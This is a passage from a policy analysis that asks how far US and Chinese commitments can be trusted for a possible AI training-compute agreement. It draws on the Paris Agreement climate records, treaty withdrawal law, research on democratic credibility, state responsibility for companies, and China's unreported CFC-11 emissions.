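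### How much was the wording to blame?

Loose wording did the most damage to the promise about the Spratlys. If Obama had asked for a list of forbidden weapons or a maximum range and China had agreed, AMTI's images could have settled much of the argument. China might have refused, but Obama would have learned something from that too. The leaders' recent statements about human control of military AI are also loosely worded.

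Better wording would have helped less with the cyber pledge, which was already reasonably exact. Judging compliance required knowing who was behind an intrusion and why, and the accuser's best evidence on both is usually secret. Compliance with a cap on training compute would be easier to judge, because inspectors would need to measure how much compute a developer used, not establish its intent.

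The South China Sea arbitration is the strongest evidence against the idea that careful drafting can make up for distrust. The Law of the Sea Convention had detailed rules and judges with the power to interpret them, but China still kept its base on Mischief Reef. The Philippines could not force China to leave, just as Nicaragua could not force the United States to pay compensation.

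## How have both states performed against their climate pledges?

Governments designed the 2015 Paris Agreement to work without enforcement of its emissions targets. The United States and China both joined on 3 September 2016, and each chose its own targets. Climate is therefore one of the few fields where the two states have made similar promises under the same treaty.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

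A member of the Paris Agreement must submit a new pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", every five years. It must also take domestic measures aimed at achieving the pledge and report regularly on its emissions. These duties are legally binding, but a state that tries and fails to reach its target has not violated the treaty, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot punish it. American negotiators wanted the targets to be non-binding, and in the last hours of the Paris conference they insisted on replacing "shall" with "should" in a sentence about rich countries' emissions cuts.

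Neither state has a spotless record on the binding duties. The United States submitted its 2035 pledge in December 2024, before the February 2025 deadline. China submitted its own on 3 November 2025, according to UNFCCC's *China’s 2035 National Determined Contributions* (2025), about nine months late, though most governments were late too. (The UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests.)

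The United States did worse on reporting. Under the convention, rich countries must send the UN an annual inventory of their emissions, and the United States missed the April 2025 deadline while it was still a member of both treaties. The Environmental Protection Agency released the inventory only after a freedom-of-information request, according to the research firm Rhodium Group's *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026). Gaffney and King doubt that this administration will publish another. The breach was minor and open, but the reporting duty was binding, unlike any of the missed emissions targets.

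### Joining and leaving twice

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Members could not give notice of withdrawal for the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. He gave notice on the first permitted day, and the country left on 4 November 2020 and stayed out for 107 days. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle reports.

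Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025. This exit was faster than the first because the three-year bar on withdrawal had already passed. The UN received the notice on 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). The United States was therefore a member throughout 2025, the year of its first Paris target.

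On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on leaving 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The UN received notice of the withdrawal from the convention on 27 February, and it takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American campaign group, calls the exit "lawless". Even if American courts agreed, the United States gave other governments the notice that the convention requires.

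The United States could have stayed in the Paris Agreement and missed every target without breaking the law. Leaving freed it from little except reporting duties and its obligations on climate finance. It left twice anyway, so weak obligations do not guarantee that the United States will stay in an agreement. If negotiators weaken an AI agreement to keep the United States in it, the country may still leave.

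### American targets and results

All four American targets are cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. The 2020 target comes from the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, before the Paris Agreement. The results are based on Gaffney and King's estimates. The 2030 projection is from Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026*, and the 2035 projection is from the 2025 edition.

| Pledge | Baseline | Deadline | Latest figure | Verdict |
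|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut of about 17% | 2005 | 2020 | 22–23% below | Met, because of the pandemic |
| Cut of 26–28% | 2005 | 2025 | 18% below | Missed |
| Cut of 50–52% | 2005 | 2030 | Projected 26–29% below | Abandoned, and far off track |
| Cut of 61–66% | 2005 | 2035 | Projected 26–35% below | Abandoned, and far off track |

The United States owes its one success to Covid-19. Gaffney and King put emissions in 2025 at 18% below 2005 and 6% below 2019. Working backwards from their figures for each year gives the levels in 2019 and 2020 as shares of the 2005 level:

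2019: 0.82 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.87, or 13% below 2005

2020: 0.82 ÷ (1.063 × 1.012 × 0.965 × 0.995 × 1.024) ≈ 0.775, or 22–23% below 2005

US emissions have fallen by about 1% a year on average since 2007, so without the pandemic the country would probably have missed its 2020 target by about three percentage points.

To meet its 2030 target, the US would now have to cut emissions by about 9% a year for five years. Its 2035 target was unrealistic from the start. In 2024, with Biden's climate policies in force, Rhodium Group projected a cut of 38–56% by 2035. Biden then pledged 61–66%. His government may have hoped for stronger policies later, but those depended on successors who had not agreed to them.

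### Chinese targets and results

China's main measure is carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. A country can cut its carbon intensity while its emissions rise if its economy grows faster than its emissions. China's 2035 pledge is its first to cut total emissions. It also covers all greenhouse gases, according to IGSD's *A First Look at China's 2035 NDC* (2025).

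| Pledge | Baseline | Deadline | Latest figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut carbon intensity by 40–45% | 2005 | 2020 | About 48% below | Met |
| Cut carbon intensity by more than 65% | 2005 | 2030 | In 2025, about 55% below on the old measure or 57% on the new one | Off track on the old measure, borderline on the new one |
| Get about 25% of energy from non-fossil sources | None | 2030 | 19.8% in 2024 | On track |
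| Install over 1,200 gigawatts (GW) of wind and solar power | None | 2030 | 1,842 GW at the end of 2025 | Met in 2024 |
| Peak carbon dioxide emissions | None | Before 2030 | Flat or falling since March 2024 | Possibly met |
| Cut net greenhouse gases by 7–10% | Peak year, not specified | 2035 | Projected 5% to more than 20% below peak | Uncertain |

The non-fossil share is from UNEP's *China's 2035 Nationally Determined Contribution Report*, a summary of China's own progress report. The wind and solar figure is from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The communiqué also reports that "clean energy" supplied 30.4% of consumption in 2025, but that figure includes natural gas, so it does not show that China has already passed its 25% target.

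It is still unclear whether China's emissions have peaked. In *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026), Lauri Myllyvirta, lead analyst at the research group Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), estimates that carbon dioxide emissions fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 and 0.5% over the first nine months. Climate Action Tracker, which rates countries' climate policies, also thinks China's emissions may have peaked, but it takes its quarterly figures from Myllyvirta, so its view is not independent confirmation.

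### How China changed its measure

China planned to cut its carbon intensity by 18% between 2020 and 2025. Its annual reports added up to a cut of 12.4%, and in September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, admitted that the targets had become "more challenging". Six months later, the government gave the cut as 17.7% in its new five-year plan.

Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, concluded that China had probably changed which emissions it counted. The old measure included all fossil fuels, even those used as raw materials in chemical plants, but left out carbon dioxide from cement-making and similar processes. The new one appears to include those processes and leave out the raw materials. Both changes improved the result, because cement output had fallen by 30% over the five years while the chemical industry had grown fast.

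The change in scope does not fully explain China's new official figure. On the old measure, China's emissions had risen by 1,430 million tonnes since 2020. Applying the new scope as he understands it, Myllyvirta estimates a rise of 1,070 million tonnes, but the official figure implies only 690 million. He cannot account for the other 380 million tonnes. China may be leaving out another category of emissions or failing to measure some emissions.

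The change also makes the 2030 pledge easier. China says that its carbon intensity in 2020 was 48.4% below the 2005 level, or 0.516 of it. It has promised to reach 0.35 by 2030:

Old measure: 0.516 × 0.876 ≈ 0.452, so China needs a further cut of 23%

New measure: 0.516 × 0.823 ≈ 0.425, so China needs a further cut of 18%

China's new five-year plan aims for 17%. That would be far too little under the old measure but almost enough under the new one. Myllyvirta says China could satisfy the new measure even if its emissions rose.

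China did not violate the Paris Agreement by changing the measure, because members may define their own targets. But it had described the old measure in a 2024 report to the UN, then changed it after falling behind, without publishing the new method. If a treaty partner did the same with a binding limit, American officials would have good reason to question its compliance. China's next report to the UN, due by the end of 2026, should explain the new method.

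### Policy or markets?

Much of the fall in US emissions since 2007 had little to do with any climate pledge. According to The Wire, the biggest cause was the switch from coal to natural gas and later to renewables. Gas replaced coal mainly because it was cheap. Power companies now generate 64% less electricity from coal than in 2007. DDP's *United States*, from a network of climate researchers, also credits state governments and occasional large federal policies.

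Markets and weather can also push emissions up. American emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, largely because a cold winter increased heating and higher natural gas prices led power companies to burn more coal. Gaffney and King found that Trump's policies had not yet made a meaningful difference, so his second exit did not cause the United States to miss its 2025 target. Federal policy matters more for future emissions. After Congress cut clean energy tax credits and the administration repealed climate rules, Rhodium Group lowered its projected emissions reduction for 2035 from 38–56% to 26–35%.

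Chinese policy deserves more of the credit for China's results, since the government has spent years building up its solar, battery and electric car industries. In the third quarter of 2026, wind, solar and nuclear generation grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand, so coal power fell. Two-thirds of the cars sold that September were electric. But some of the fall in emissions came from a property slump, which has cut demand for cement and steel, and from the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which has reduced oil use. Emissions could rebound if construction recovers, though electric cars already on the road would continue to save oil.

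### Does China just pick easier targets?

China's wind and solar pledges suggest that it sets targets below what it can build. In October 2021 it formally promised 1,200 GW of capacity by 2030, and it reached that about six years early. Its new target is 3,600 GW by 2035, which it could reach by adding about 176 GW a year. It added 430 GW in 2025. Climate Action Tracker's profile of *China* projects that capacity could reach 4,277 GW by 2030, so China may pass the new target five years early.

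China's 2035 emissions target also looked easy to meet at first. Climate Action Tracker (2025) expected emissions to fall to 10% below their peak by then, even in its conservative scenario. A year later, partly because of revised historical data, the expected fall in that scenario is only 5%, which would miss the target, so China may have to do more than it planned. Climate Action Tracker estimates that even if China meets the target, its emissions will still be about 28% above their 2010 level, whereas the United States had promised to cut its own by well over half.

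Carbon intensity is the main exception, because China set a target it was not sure to meet. The target turned out to be hard, in part because the pandemic slowed growth and the recovery relied on heavy industry. IDDRI, a French policy institute, reads the 17% goal in the new plan as an admission that the original 2030 pledge is too difficult.

On the whole, though, China promises what it already expects to do, and the United States has promised more than its domestic politics allowed it to deliver. China's approach has the advantage that other governments can plan around modest targets that a state usually meets. But neither approach would be possible under an AI agreement, because the two governments would negotiate a single cap on training compute that both would have to obey.

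### Targets that suit an industry

China gave up little to meet its wind and solar pledge. It makes about 85% of the world's solar panels, and clean energy industries produced more than a third of its economic growth in 2025. The pledge committed China to buying more of what its own factories sell. Under an AI agreement, each government would instead have to hold back an industry it wants to grow.

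China's promises on coal are a closer parallel. In April 2021, Xi Jinping said that China would strictly control new coal power plants, strictly limit growth in coal consumption until 2025, and reduce consumption over the following five years. CREA's *China Climate Transition Outlook 2025* (2025) found that China would fail to keep the first two promises and that its new climate pledge omitted the third. After power shortages, officials began approving new plants in large numbers in 2022. Developers proposed a record 161 GW of new and revived coal projects in 2025, according to the tracker's profile.

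Xi promised to "strictly control" new coal plants, which local officials and industry wanted, and China built them anyway once energy security seemed to be at stake. China can reply that the pledge set no numerical limit, that the new plants are partly backup for wind and solar, and that coal plants generated less electricity in 2025 than in 2024. These are fair points about emissions. The pledge is only one case, and a political commitment, but it bears more directly on an AI agreement than China's solar construction does, because it was a promise of restraint.

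China's change to how it measures carbon intensity is a more practical warning. A government close to a cap on training compute could decide that the cap covers only a model's initial training, and exclude compute used to generate training data or improve the model afterwards. An AI agreement would need to state what counts towards the cap and bar either side from changing the counting method on its own.

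## Can either government bind its successors?

An AI agreement would have to outlast the leaders who sign it. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could run for decades, and the American presidency has changed parties three times since Xi Jinping took charge of the Communist Party in 2012. The legal form of an American promise affects how hard it is to make, but has less effect than one might expect on how hard it is to drop.

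### Four ways for the United States to make a promise

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go to the Senate, and call other binding agreements executive agreements. More than 90% of American international agreements are executive agreements, according to estimates collected in *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023).

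| Route | Who must approve it | Who can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | The president, in practice | INF Treaty |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house of Congress | The president, unless a law forbids it; disputed for trade | WTO agreements |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | The president | Vietnam peace agreement of 1973 |
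| Political commitment | The president alone | The president | Iran nuclear deal |

Congress can approve a congressional-executive agreement after the president negotiates it, or authorise a whole class of agreements in advance. A sole executive agreement must rest on the president's constitutional powers. Courts have upheld such agreements for settling financial claims with foreign governments, but Mulligan finds it unclear how courts would rule if Congress opposed one and the president's own authority was doubtful. Presidents also make agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty.

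Some agreements are hard to classify. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) calls the Paris Agreement a sole executive agreement, but the Obama administration justified joining partly by citing existing laws that let it carry out the agreement.

A president who could not win over two-thirds of the Senate could try a congressional-executive agreement on AI instead. In 1972, both houses of Congress approved such an agreement with the Soviet Union, an interim one that froze the number of missile launchers. Acting without Congress would be riskier, because under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 a president needs a treaty or authority from Congress to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. Nobody has decided whether a cap on training compute would count as a limit on armaments.

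### Who can end them

The U.S. Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. In the nineteenth century, Congress and the president usually ended treaties together. In 1899 President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland on his own, and over the twentieth century it became normal for presidents to end treaties without Congress.

The best-known case of a president ending a treaty alone benefited China. When President Carter recognised the government in Beijing, he also ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. No single reason won a majority, but four justices thought the dispute was for politicians to settle. In 2002 a federal court also dismissed a challenge by 32 members of Congress to the American withdrawal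 from the ABM Treaty.

In 2020 the administration ignored a law requiring it to give Congress 120 days' notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty. The Justice Department argued that only the president may decide to leave a treaty and that Congress cannot restrict the decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), this appears to be the first time the executive branch had publicly claimed an exclusive power to withdraw from treaties.

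Congress responded in 2023 with a law that bars a president from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It appears to be the first such ban for any treaty, and no court has tested it. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges might now be less willing to dismiss a challenge as a political question, since the president would be defying a statute. But a plaintiff would first have to show a personal injury from the withdrawal, and members of Congress who sue have usually failed to show such an injury.

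Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that leaving an agreement should require the same approval as entering it. Nevitt and Patel find this "mirror image" rule attractive but note that no court has squarely adopted it. Most legal scholars accept that a president may leave a treaty if its terms allow it and Congress has not said otherwise.

Congressional-executive agreements may not be harder for a president to leave. In 2018 the Justice Department concluded that President Trump could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) without Congress, because the law approving it did not restrict withdrawal. Critics replied that the Constitution gives Congress control of foreign commerce. A new agreement replaced NAFTA before anyone could test the argument. *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (Zirpoli, 2025) still treats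 the question as open.

Congress could restrict withdrawal from an AI agreement by law, as it did for NATO, or the Senate could attach a similar condition to its consent. China would be unwise to rely heavily on either. A president might ignore the restriction, as one did when leaving the Open Skies Treaty, and under international law a head of state's notice of withdrawal is generally enough if it follows the treaty's terms. A later Congress could also pass a law that conflicts with the agreement. American courts would apply the newer law, although the United States would still be obligated to China to comply with the agreement.

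Presidents can reverse each other's exits too. Nevitt and Patel think a future president could use the Senate's 1992 approval to rejoin the climate convention without a new vote, and could be back in the Paris Agreement within 120 days of taking office. Rejoining an AI agreement between only the United States and China would be harder, because the American exit would have ended it and China would have to agree to start again.

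### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested whether treaties, which require a Senate vote, outlast executive agreements, even if a president can leave either about as easily. He took 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 and used the State Department's annual list, *Treaties in Force*, to see when each one disappeared. He compared them using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. He controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the branches of government.

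Treaties lasted longer than comparable congressional-executive agreements. In an earlier draft, Nyarko suggested that this is because two-thirds of the Senate is hard to win. A president who seeks those votes anyway shows that he takes the promise seriously, so partners should trust it more.

The weakness of Nyarko's study is that it counts failures without considering how long the parties meant each agreement to last, as Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*. The United States made four food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, each with a limited term and revised quantities. A study like Nyarko's would record these as four short-lived agreements, even though the two governments cooperated steadily for a decade. Among the 76 American agreements in Koremenos's own random sample, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed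 term, and far more likely to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably.

The first START treaty, for example, is no longer on the State Department's list of treaties in force, even though it ran for its full fifteen years and the United States and Russia replaced it.

Nyarko's sample also misses some withdrawals because of its dates. The ABM Treaty is too old to be included. The INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the climate convention were all still in force in 2012, so a study ending that year would count them as treaties that lasted. Trump has since withdrawn the United States from the first two and announced an exit from the third. These are only three treaties out of hundreds, but the Senate had approved all three, and they include the kind of promise China would care about.

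Nyarko's result is still useful as a description. Presidents probably choose the treaty form for commitments they expect to keep, so a partner may be able to infer something about their intentions from the form, though less about the next president's. Koremenos's work also suggests that a permanent AI treaty might be a mistake, because AI is so hard to predict. She finds that states tend to choose fixed terms when the future is very uncertain, and the chance to renegotiate can give them a reason to comply until the term ends. The expiry of New START shows the risk that the parties to a fixed-term treaty may not agree on a replacement.

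### Treaties the United States signed and left

A president's signature commits a successor to even less. The table lists some major treaties that the United States has signed but never ratified.

| Treaty | US signature | What the Senate did |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 24 April 1970 | Received it in 1971; never held a floor vote |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | 5 October 1977 | Received it in 1978; never held a floor vote |
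| SALT II, on long-range nuclear weapons | 18 June 1979 | Put it aside in January 1980, at Carter's request |
| Convention on discrimination against women | 17 July 1980 | Committee backed it in 1994 and 2002; no floor vote |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | 16 February 1995 | Never received it |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against |
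| Kyoto Protocol, on greenhouse gases | 12 November 1998 | Never received it |
| Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | 31 December 2000 | Never received it |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | 30 July 2009 | Rejected it on 4 December 2012; the 61–38 majority fell short of two-thirds |

The Law of the Sea Convention does not belong in this table, because the United States never signed it. In July 1994 the Clinton administration signed a separate agreement revising the convention's rules on seabed mining, and in October it sent both to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on either.

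Other governments had warning that the Senate might reject the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate agreement that required the United States to cut emissions but set no limits for developing countries in the same period. China was the most important of those countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it to the Senate.

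The four signatures from 1995 to 2000 were all Clinton's. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol two months after taking office, and in May 2002 he told the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join the International Criminal Court. Neither act broke a ratified treaty, but a Chinese negotiator would have been foolish to treat Clinton's signature as a promise by the United States.

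### Following the rules anyway

The United States sometimes follows treaties it has not ratified. American courts and officials treat much of the Vienna Convention as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they are obliged to. According to Mulligan, some in the Senate dispute this for parts of the convention. Since 1983 the United States has also accepted most of the Law of the Sea Convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters as customary law. It has observed a moratorium on nuclear tests since 1992.

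SALT II is the most relevant example because it limited weapons and involved a rival. Ronald Reagan campaigned against the treaty in 1980, but as president he kept to its limits on long-range missiles and bombers, provided the Soviet Union did the same. He abandoned the limits in 1986, citing Soviet violations, and the United States exceeded one that November. The treaty never entered into force. If it had, it would have expired at the end of 1985, so Reagan observed it for longer than its text would have required.

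He did so largely because it suited the United States, which did not want the Soviet Union to build more missiles. A successor who opposes an agreement may also keep it because it suits the country, whatever the agreement's legal form.

The United States does not follow every unratified treaty. The Convention on the Rights of the Child forbids life sentences without the possibility of release for crimes committed before age 18, but some American states still allow them.

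### What China has signed and left

China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the same day, and neither has ratified it. China also signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998 and still hasn't ratified it 28 years later. The United States ratified that covenant in 1992 but has not ratified its companion on economic and social rights, which China ratified in 2001.

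China has a better record than the United States of joining the other treaties. It has ratified the Law of the Sea Convention and the conventions on children, women and disabled people. It also joined the Kyoto Protocol, though the protocol set no emissions limit for China. It has ratified promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the nuclear-free zones in Africa and the South Pacific. The United States signed the same promises in 1996 but has not ratified them.

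Joining a treaty is a poor measure of reliability, however. China ratified the Law of the Sea Convention and then rejected the 2016 ruling under it. The United States is sometimes slow to ratify treaties because it takes legal duties seriously, but that hardly explains why the Senate rejected a disability convention modelled partly on American law.

Failure to ratify a treaty also means different things in the two countries. An American president may want a treaty but lack the Senate votes. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides whether to ratify important treaties, but it rarely refuses the party leadership anything. If the leaders wanted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, China could ratify it within months. China's delay is therefore better evidence of its leaders' wishes than most American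 delays are of a president's. The covenant guarantees free expression and genuine elections, which would be awkward for a one-party state.

China's position on the test ban may be more tactical. The treaty cannot enter into force until both countries, among others, ratify it, so China would gain little by going first. The United States can make the same argument, so each government can use the other's delay to excuse its own.

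The same Standing Committee of China's legislature decides whether to leave important treaties. On paper, a Chinese leader therefore needs legislative approval to leave one, and an American president apparently does not. The difference shows how little a treaty partner can learn from the text of a constitution.

### Do democracies make firmer promises?

Many political scientists have argued that democracies can commit themselves more credibly than dictatorships can. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) supplied much of the theory. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down loses support at home, a loss Fearon called an audience cost. Leaders who face high audience costs have more reason not to bluff, so their threats are more believable. Fearon suggested that these costs are generally higher for elected leaders.

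Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that a government's international promises are more credible when its legislature regularly takes part in making them, because opponents have to reveal themselves early and legislators who agree are more likely to pass the laws needed to comply. Charles Lipson added in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that foreigners can follow a democracy's public debates, and that its constitution normally carries commitments over from one government to the next.

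This argument has a gap where successors are concerned, because audience costs fall on the leader who breaks his own word. A challenger who campaigns against an agreement faces no such penalty for ending it, and his voters may reward him. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement after campaigning against both in 2016, and staying in them would have broken his promise to voters.

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch made this objection in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), arguing that changing majorities make democratic policy unstable. They found that democracies were less likely than other states to help their allies in war. Most of the other evidence suggests that democracies are more reliable. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz considered the problem of changeable voters in a 1996 article, but found that alliances between democracies had lasted longer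 than alliances between other pairs of states. In a 2003 study of alliances in wartime, Brett Ashley Leeds found that non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break their promises.

Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel later studied changes of leader. They found that in non-democracies, a new leader who depended on different social groups from his predecessor was more likely to break an alliance, but they found no such effect in democracies. So turnover by itself may be less dangerous than it looks, provided that the institutions around the leader stay in place.

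All of these studies concern alliances, whose members usually want the same thing. An AI agreement would be between two rivals, only one of them a democracy, whereas the long-lived alliances in Gaubatz's study were between democracies. The United States is also a major power, and Leeds found that major powers were more likely to break their alliance commitments in wartime.

The studies also rely mostly on a period when American parties agreed more about foreign policy. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988, but New START by only 71 to 26 in 2010. According to Nyarko, the Senate approved 19 treaties under Obama, whose administration concluded 524 executive agreements in its first term alone.

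Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, argues in *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) that extreme partisanship is weakening the advantages democracies used to have. When the parties want opposite things, policy changes more at each election, and partners have less reason to believe that a promise will survive the next one. In an earlier survey experiment in Britain, she found that prompting respondents to think about American polarization made them more pessimistic about relations with the United States. British opinion is an imperfect guide to what Chinese officials think, but those officials have seen the same American elections and have less reason to be forgiving.

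### One party, few brakes

China has had one ruling party since 1949 and one leader since 2012. Its government doesn't face elections, so it can plan for decades, and there is no opposition party that might take office and withdraw from its agreements. This is an advantage for a long-term agreement, at least while the leader still wants it.

Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that dictators, like elected leaders, can be held to their word if senior colleagues are able to remove them for backing down and foreigners can see that this might happen. She compared how often countries resisted with force when different kinds of state threatened them. Threats from most types of autocracy, including single-party regimes, were about as credible as threats from democracies. The main exceptions were personal dictatorships, where the leader controls the people who might punish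 him.

By that standard, China's promises have probably become less secure under Xi. In March 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the two-term limit on the presidency. The presidency matters less than his party post, which never had a formal limit, but the vote ended the expectation that he would hand over power after ten years. In October 2022 he took a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. Outsiders cannot be sure how free those allies are to object, so they have little reason to count on them to restrain him.

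The end of zero-Covid showed how quickly China's government can reverse a policy. Xi defended zero-Covid at the party congress in October 2022. After protests in several cities in late November, the government dropped most of its controls on 7 December and reopened the borders a month later. No court or legislature had to approve the change. The policy was already failing, so abandoning it may have been sensible, and doing so broke no promise to a foreign government. But the same small group of leaders would decide whether to stay in an AI agreement, with as few checks on their decision.

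China's treatment of its alliance with the Soviet Union is a closer and more reassuring parallel. The two states signed the treaty in February 1950 for thirty years, with automatic renewal unless one of them gave a year's notice. By 1969 their soldiers were shooting at each other across the border. China still waited until April 1979, under Deng Xiaoping, to announce that it would not renew the treaty, which expired a year later. China therefore followed the treaty's terms for ending it, although by then the alliance had been worthless for well over a decade.

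The two governments also differ in how much warning they give before reversing course. American elections come on fixed dates, and candidates usually tell voters which agreements they dislike, so Beijing could have known for months that the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement were in danger. China might reverse course with no public debate beforehand. Xi is 73 and has named no successor, and an agreement meant to last for decades would have to survive a transfer of power in Beijing whose date nobody in Washington can predict.

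## When companies break the rules, is the state cheating?

A government can intend to comply with an agreement while companies or local officials on its territory break it. It can also falsely claim that they acted against its wishes. An AI agreement would raise this problem constantly, because private companies train most of the models it would limit.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

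Lawyers usually start from the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The commission is a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under the articles, a state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own, including failures to act.

International law treats the conduct of every part of government as the state's own, including that of courts, provinces and officials who exceed their instructions. A private company's conduct is usually not attributed to the state. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, it is attributed only if the company was in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. State ownership alone is not enough, though WTO subsidy disputes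 also raise the question of how much ownership matters.

It is hard to prove that a state directed a private group's actions. The United States supported the Contra rebels, but in the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice did not hold it responsible for all their abuses of civilians, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

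A duty of diligence is easier to breach. The state promises to make a reasonable effort to stop others from doing something, so it breaks the promise if it doesn't make that effort, and nobody has to prove that it ordered the act. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the same court held that such a duty requires a state to pass rules and to enforce them with some vigilance. A state that inspects seriously and still misses a violator has kept its promise. Some treaties go further and make the state guarantee a result, so it is in breach if the result isn't achieved, however hard it tried.

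### Can't or won't?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they join. They attributed much non-compliance to ambiguous wording or to governments that lack the money, expertise or authority to carry out their promises. They preferred openness, technical help and patient negotiation to sanctions, which are expensive and rarely used.

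George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They suspected that compliance looked good mainly because most treaties require little that states would not do anyway. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, states gain more by cheating, so the threat of punishment has to be greater.

Both sides could be right about different violations. But a government partly determines how well it can enforce the rules, since it decides how many inspectors to hire and whom they may visit. Its claim that it can't enforce them therefore becomes less convincing the longer it has known about the problem.

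### The CFC-11 case

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Global production of CFC-11 was supposed to end by 2010. Governments report their own production, and their reports showed almost none left.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000. Changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that rise. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a northern source. In Hawaii, levels of CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with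 those of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Old foam and demolished buildings seemed unlikely to release so much, so Montzka and colleagues suspected new, unreported production.

In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They took measurements from one South Korean and one Japanese island and traced the pollution back along the winds that had carried it there. NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the global monitoring networks, gives the emissions before, during and after the increase in its *Factsheet for two papers* (2021).

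| Period | World, thousand tonnes a year | Eastern China, thousand tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China's emissions of two other chemicals, one used to make CFC-11 and the other usually produced alongside it, followed a similar pattern. This suggests that factories there had been making new CFC-11. Nobody has located the rest of the global increase, because the monitoring networks have gaps.

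### What China knew and did

The companies seem to have used CFC-11 to save money. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies undercover in 2018 and tested samples. In *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, Yang (2024) recounts the group's theory that new building standards and the phase-out of a substitute chemical had driven up the substitute's price, so small manufacturers secretly went back to CFC-11.

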